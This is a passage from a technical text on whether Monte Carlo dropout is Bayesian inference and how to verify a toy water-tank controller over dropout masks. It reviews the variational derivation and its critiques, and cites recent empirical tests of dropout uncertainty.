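Nobody can compute this exactly for a network with thousands of weights. *Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q until it is as close as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(w)/p(w)) over draws from q. Minimising the divergence from q to the posterior is equivalent to minimising

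−E[log p(data | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where E averages over draws from q. The first term favours weights that fit the data, and the second penalises a q that strays from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose q to be dropout itself. Each draw from q starts with the same weight matrix for each layer and sets the outgoing weights of every dropped neuron to zero. The matrices are adjustable, and the dropout rates are given. The matrix for the tank's output layer is (1, 1, 0.25), so q gives probability 0.512 to those weights, 0.128 to (1, 1, 0), and so on for the other six masks.

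To get from this objective to ordinary dropout training, they draw one mask for each training example and use the loss under that mask to estimate the average loss over all masks. They then approximate the KL term by a constant times the sum of the squared weights, a standard penalty on large weights called *weight decay*. A network trained with dropout and weight decay would therefore already be doing variational inference, and averaging T passes would estimate the Bayesian prediction.

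The derivation assumes a Gaussian prior, with a length-scale l that sets its width, and Gaussian noise of precision τ (one divided by the variance) in the training targets. It also assumes dropout before every layer of weights. With dropout rate p and N training examples, the weight decay λ has to satisfy

λ = (1 − p) · l² / (2Nτ)

A designer who picks λ by trial and error therefore also sets the noise level 1/τ, which Gal and Ghahramani's formula for the predictive variance adds to the spread of the passes. They conclude that a dropout network is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. The review *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) agrees, calling dropout with weight decay "proper variational inference at no extra cost".

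### More data need not shrink the spread

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout at a fixed rate does not do this, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove a version of the claim in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training minimises the average loss, which doesn't change if every training example is copied the same number of times. An agent that uses dropout as its posterior therefore has the same posterior whether it has seen the data once or a thousand times. They admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived, since real data sets grow by new examples instead of copies.

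A model with one weight shows the problem with new data. Suppose the model has to learn a constant from N noisy measurements that average 1. The noise has variance 1 and the prior on the weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The exact posterior is then normal with mean N/(N + 1) and standard deviation 1/√(N + 1). Dropout at rate 0.2 makes the weight θ with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Up to a constant, Gal and Ghahramani's objective is

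N/2 · (0.8(1 − θ)² + 0.2) + 0.4θ²

and its minimum is at θ = N/(N + 1), exactly the posterior mean. But the standard deviation of the dropout weight is 0.4θ, which *rises* with N.

| Measurements | Exact posterior, standard deviation | Dropout at rate 0.2 | Dropout with a tuned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.25 (rate 0.44) |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.09 (rate 0.01) |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (rate 3 × 10⁻²²) |
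| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | effectively 0 |

After 10,000 measurements, a weight of 0 is a hundred standard deviations from the posterior mean, but dropout still sets the weight to 0 in one pass out of five.

A wider layer has a smaller spread, but the spread still doesn't shrink with more data. If that single weight is split across 100 neurons, the standard deviation of their sum settles at about 0.05.

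### Tuning the dropout rate

The main reply to Osband, shown in the last column of the table, is to fit the dropout rate to the data too. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) reports that most applications set the rate arbitrarily, often to 0.5, or search over a grid. *Concrete Dropout*, by Yarin Gal, Jiri Hron and Alex Kendall, adjusts it by gradient descent instead. Gradient descent can't work through mask values that jump between 0 and 1, so the method trains with a smooth mask that can take values in between. The paper reports better-calibrated uncertainty in large models.

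Tuning the dropout rate adds the switch's entropy to the objective, which favours rates near 0.5. In the one-weight model the best rate is 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ = N²/(2(N + 1)) is how much worse the rest of the objective gets when the weight is off. The rate now falls as data accumulate, so Osband's objection no longer applies as stated. But it falls exponentially, while the true standard deviation falls only as 1/√N, and by 100 measurements dropout greatly understates the uncertainty. A weight that is either 0 or θ can't match a bell curve that slowly narrows. Osband and colleagues similarly note that tuning improves the approximation in the limit but comes with no guarantee about its speed or error.

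Tuning the dropout rate changes the controller being verified, so the certificate has to use the rates that training ended with. In the tank example, a full tank overflows exactly when the first neuron drops out, so lowering the rate from 0.2 to 0.01 with the same trained weights would cut the probability of that overflow from 0.2 to 0.01. In a wide network each neuron matters less, and the entropy term pulls the tuned rate back towards 0.5, where all masks are equally likely and checking the likely ones first saves no computation.

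### A divergence that does not exist

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a gap in the derivation. The KL divergence from q to the prior is defined only if q gives zero probability to everything that has zero probability under the prior. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any single point, but dropout puts all of its probability on finitely many points. The divergence is therefore undefined, or infinite by the usual convention, whatever the trained weights are, so an objective that includes it can't be minimised.

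Gal and Ghahramani had replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian. In the one-weight model, if these Gaussians have standard deviation ε, the KL term becomes approximately

ln(1/ε) + 0.4θ² + constant

The first part is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. But it doesn't depend on θ, so subtracting it leaves the best θ unchanged, and only the weight decay remains. Hron and colleagues prove this for the general case. They also prove that Gal's other repair, which replaces the continuous prior with a fine grid of values, has the same limit. They call this limit the quasi-KL divergence.

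The repair keeps the training procedure usable but loses part of the Bayesian interpretation. A true KL divergence is never negative, so the variational objective bounds how probable the data are under the model, and a designer can use that bound to compare priors. The quasi-KL divergence can be negative and doesn't give this bound. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why people have to choose the prior's settings by grid search. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

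Dropout variants that multiply each neuron's output by Gaussian noise have a similar problem, because the noise scales all of a neuron's outgoing weights together and so confines their distribution to a line. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) also shows that the prior behind one such variant generally gives a posterior with infinite total probability.

Gal's thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, relates dropout to spike-and-slab priors, which combine a continuous distribution with a lump of probability at exactly zero. Under such a prior, a weight can be exactly 0, but the other dropout value, θ, still has probability zero.

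### Whether dropout is Bayesian at all

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is not. One of their tests fits a curve as a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps, a problem whose exact posterior has a formula. Dropout keeps or drops each bump, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves. None of these is the true curve, so dropout gives it probability zero. The divergence from the exact posterior to dropout is infinite, while for the Gaussian approximations they tried it is between 0.8 and 4.2.

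This test is so strict that any finite collection of networks fails it, including an ensemble of separately trained networks, which is often the best practical way to estimate uncertainty. The argument about where the points lie is stronger. A dropout distribution always has many peaks, even when the exact posterior has only one, and the peaks lie at the trained weights and at copies of them with some entries set to zero. In the one-weight model the peaks are at θ and 0, although no measurement supported 0.

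Le Folgoc and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which the prior includes a random switch for each weight. Training finds a single best value for the weights, and the controller then samples the switches from the prior, so the data never update the switches. The way dropout rates are chosen in practice fits this interpretation. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes the dropout probability as a fixed value that the user chooses outside the variational fit. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a rate of 12.5%, chosen because accuracy peaked between 8% and 18%. Such a rate may be a good choice, but it does not measure how uncertain the weights are.

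### Tests of dropout's uncertainty in 2025 and 2026

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared small dropout networks with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose weights were sampled from the posterior. The training data were 15, 50 or 150 points on a one-dimensional curve, with a gap in the middle. Both Bayesian methods became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the spread of the dropout predictions stayed almost constant everywhere. The same happened in two dimensions with a hole in the data, even though the errors inside the hole were large. Combining several networks trained from different random starting points gave uncertainty closer to the Bayesian pattern, but required training every network. These were toy problems with one or two inputs, and the paper calls for more experiments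 before anyone rejects the method.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested six methods on artificial classification problems with between 250 and 10,000 training points. On familiar inputs, dropout was reasonably well *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies, and its average uncertainty fell or stayed constant as the data grew. This is compatible with Osband's objection, since new data can move the weights to where the masks happen to agree more. Far from the data, the dropout network gave class probabilities close to 1 with almost no uncertainty. Other ReLU networks in the study, including ensembles, did much the same. A ReLU network becomes linear far enough from the data, and the final step that converts its outputs into probabilities then saturates. A controller that outputs a drain or a steering angle has no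 such step, so the flat spread that Djupskås and colleagues found is the more relevant warning for it.

On real images, dropout often performs worse than the alternatives. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) compared it with an ensemble of five networks and with Masksembles, which trains and runs one network under a small fixed set of masks (five here). The table gives the AUC for detecting images from an unfamiliar data set.

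| Familiar images | Dropout, 5 random masks | Masksembles, 5 fixed masks | Ensemble of 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84.2% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| MiniImageNet photographs | 81.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| BloodMNIST blood cells | 93.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| PathMNIST tissue samples | 89.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

The paper proposes a rival method, so dropout may not have had the most careful tuning, and on tissue samples dropout beat both alternatives in the table. Still, the comparison with Masksembles matters for a designer who needs a proof, because its five fixed masks were the better detector in three of the four cases and, like any saved set of masks, need only one proof each.

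### Randomness the controller runs and randomness the designer believes in

Whether dropout approximates a Bayesian posterior does not affect a certificate over masks that the controller actually draws. If a full tank overflows whenever the first neuron drops out, and the software drops that neuron one time in five, then in the long run about one in five full tanks will overflow. This frequency comes from the random number generator, not the training data, so it holds even if dropout is worthless as Bayesian inference.

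A probability can also express how plausible something is, given what we know. Grefsrud and colleagues compare the two meanings. A Gaussian weight posterior can produce either kind of probability, depending on how the engineer uses it. Suppose the tank controller's three output weights have normal distributions centred on their trained values, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, each with standard deviation 0.1. When the tank is full, the drain is the sum of the first and third weights. This sum has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.14, so the probability that it falls below 0.5 and the tank overflows is 0.0002.

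If the controller samples its weights at every step, the 0.0002 is a frequency, and about two in 10,000 full tanks will overflow. This holds whether or not 0.1 was a good estimate of the uncertainty. If the controller instead runs the mean network without sampling, no tank overflows, as we proved with the reachable sets in the first section. The 0.0002 is then a degree of belief that a full tank would overflow under the weights that unlimited data would reveal, which are not the weights the controller uses. An engineer who wants to know whether the deployed network lets a full tank overflow should verify that network directly, because the answer is a definite yes or no.

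When the unknown is a property of the plant, the right kind of probability is the designer's degree of belief. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 1% chance that the inflow is really 1.1 per step instead of 0.5. The mean network drains 1 per step, so at the higher inflow an empty tank would gain 0.1 per step and overflow at the eleventh. So the designer should assign a 1% probability to an overflow within eleven steps. If a calculation instead redraws the inflow independently at every step, an overflow in that time requires the higher value eleven times in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²². Redrawing at every step, as Wicker and colleagues do for their plant model, can therefore badly understate the risk from an unknown constant.

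Before the software draws a held mask, 0.8 is both the long-run frequency of safe masks and a sensible degree of belief that the next tank will get a safe one. Once the software has drawn and logged the mask, the engineer can check it and change that degree of belief to 1 if the mask is safe or 0 if it is not.

### Finite masks and unbounded weights

Whether a controller acts on random samples is separate from how many outcomes the sampling can have. With finitely many masks, the probability of safety can be computed exactly by adding up the probabilities of the safe masks, and a designer who excludes the unsafe masks is certain that the controller is safe.

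Gaussian weights are unbounded, so a tank controller that samples them always has a nonzero chance of causing an overflow. One remedy is to truncate the distribution, as Lechner and colleagues do. If each of the tank's output weights must stay within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean, the drain never falls below 0.5 and the tank can't overflow, however long it runs. The controller then discards and redraws 3.7% of its weight samples. The alternative is to leave the controller unchanged and count every draw outside those limits as a failure, as methods based on weight boxes do. This proves that the failure probability is at most 3.7%, but the true value is about 0.02%.

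The finite range of computer-generated random numbers doesn't rule out a negative drain weight. A common method that starts from 53 random bits can't produce a value more than about 8.6 standard deviations from the mean, but a drain weight that far below its mean is negative.

Finite support can make the arithmetic harder. For a single linear layer in a single state, the Gaussian calculation above needs one value from a table of the normal distribution, whereas the exact probability over masks requires the hard knapsack count. With several random layers, neither has a simple formula. Masks can still be listed or grouped, while the Gaussian case relies on boxes or samples.

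Tuning the dropout rates can make dropout masks harder to distinguish from a Bayesian weight posterior. If a controller trained with smooth switches also uses them at run time, each switch can take any value between 0 and 1, so a list of masks no longer covers the controller's behaviour. The interval for a free switch still covers every value, because it runs from zero to the full scaled output, but the groups that fix some switches at exactly 0 or 1 now have probability zero. The designer can divide each switch's range into short intervals and add up their probabilities, or round the switches to 0 and 1 and verify the resulting controller.

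### What a mask certificate leaves out

The tank's 0.8 probability that a random mask is safe depends on the plant model, which assumes an inflow of 0.5. If the inflow is really 1.1, the masks 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0 can also cause an overflow, and the probability falls to 0.64. A proof can allow for smaller errors in the inflow. For every inflow up to 1, any mask that keeps the first neuron leaves the next level at or below 1, so the probability is at least 0.8 across that range. A designer who is 95% sure that the inflow stays in this range can therefore be at least 76% sure (0.95 × 0.8) that the next random mask is safe. This 76% is a degree of belief because the 95% is also a degree of belief.

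**Unfamiliar inputs.** The certificate covers every state in X, including states that never occurred in training, and nothing outside X. X can be the whole tank for a level sensor, but for a camera it is usually a small neighbourhood around recorded images. The simulated car that drove perfectly in clear weather did much worse when the tests included rain. The spread across masks doesn't reliably show when an input lies outside X, since it stayed flat where Djupskås and colleagues had no data.

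Verification treats the trained weights as fixed and detects bad weights only if they violate the written requirement. For example, the tank's mean network empties a full tank in two steps and keeps it empty, which satisfies "no overflow" but would be useless for storing water. A weight posterior is meant to account for quite different weights that fit the data equally well. Dropout masks only delete parts of one solution, so an error in that solution can persist in every subnetwork. The solution also depends on chance. When Djupskås and colleagues trained the same dropout network from four random starting points, its mean squared error ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. Because retraining changes the weights, every retrained controller needs a new certificate.

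The probabilities P(z) assume that the switches are independent. Suppose a programming error makes the tank's software use one random number for all three neurons. Each neuron still drops out 20% of the time, so counting how often each one is off won't reveal the error. But the mask 0, 0, 0 now has probability 0.2 instead of 0.008. With fresh masks, the probability that an empty tank overflows within three steps rises from 0.00008 to 0.008. Testers can catch the error by counting whole masks or pairs of switches.

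A generator can also pass every statistical test and still be predictable. Statement (c) requires the state to be independent of the next mask. An opponent who knows the seed and can pour water into the tank can break this independence by filling the tank just before a step on which the first neuron drops out. Such a step occurs within 20 steps with probability 98.8%. Without the opponent, a tank that starts empty has a 1.3% chance of overflowing within 100 steps.
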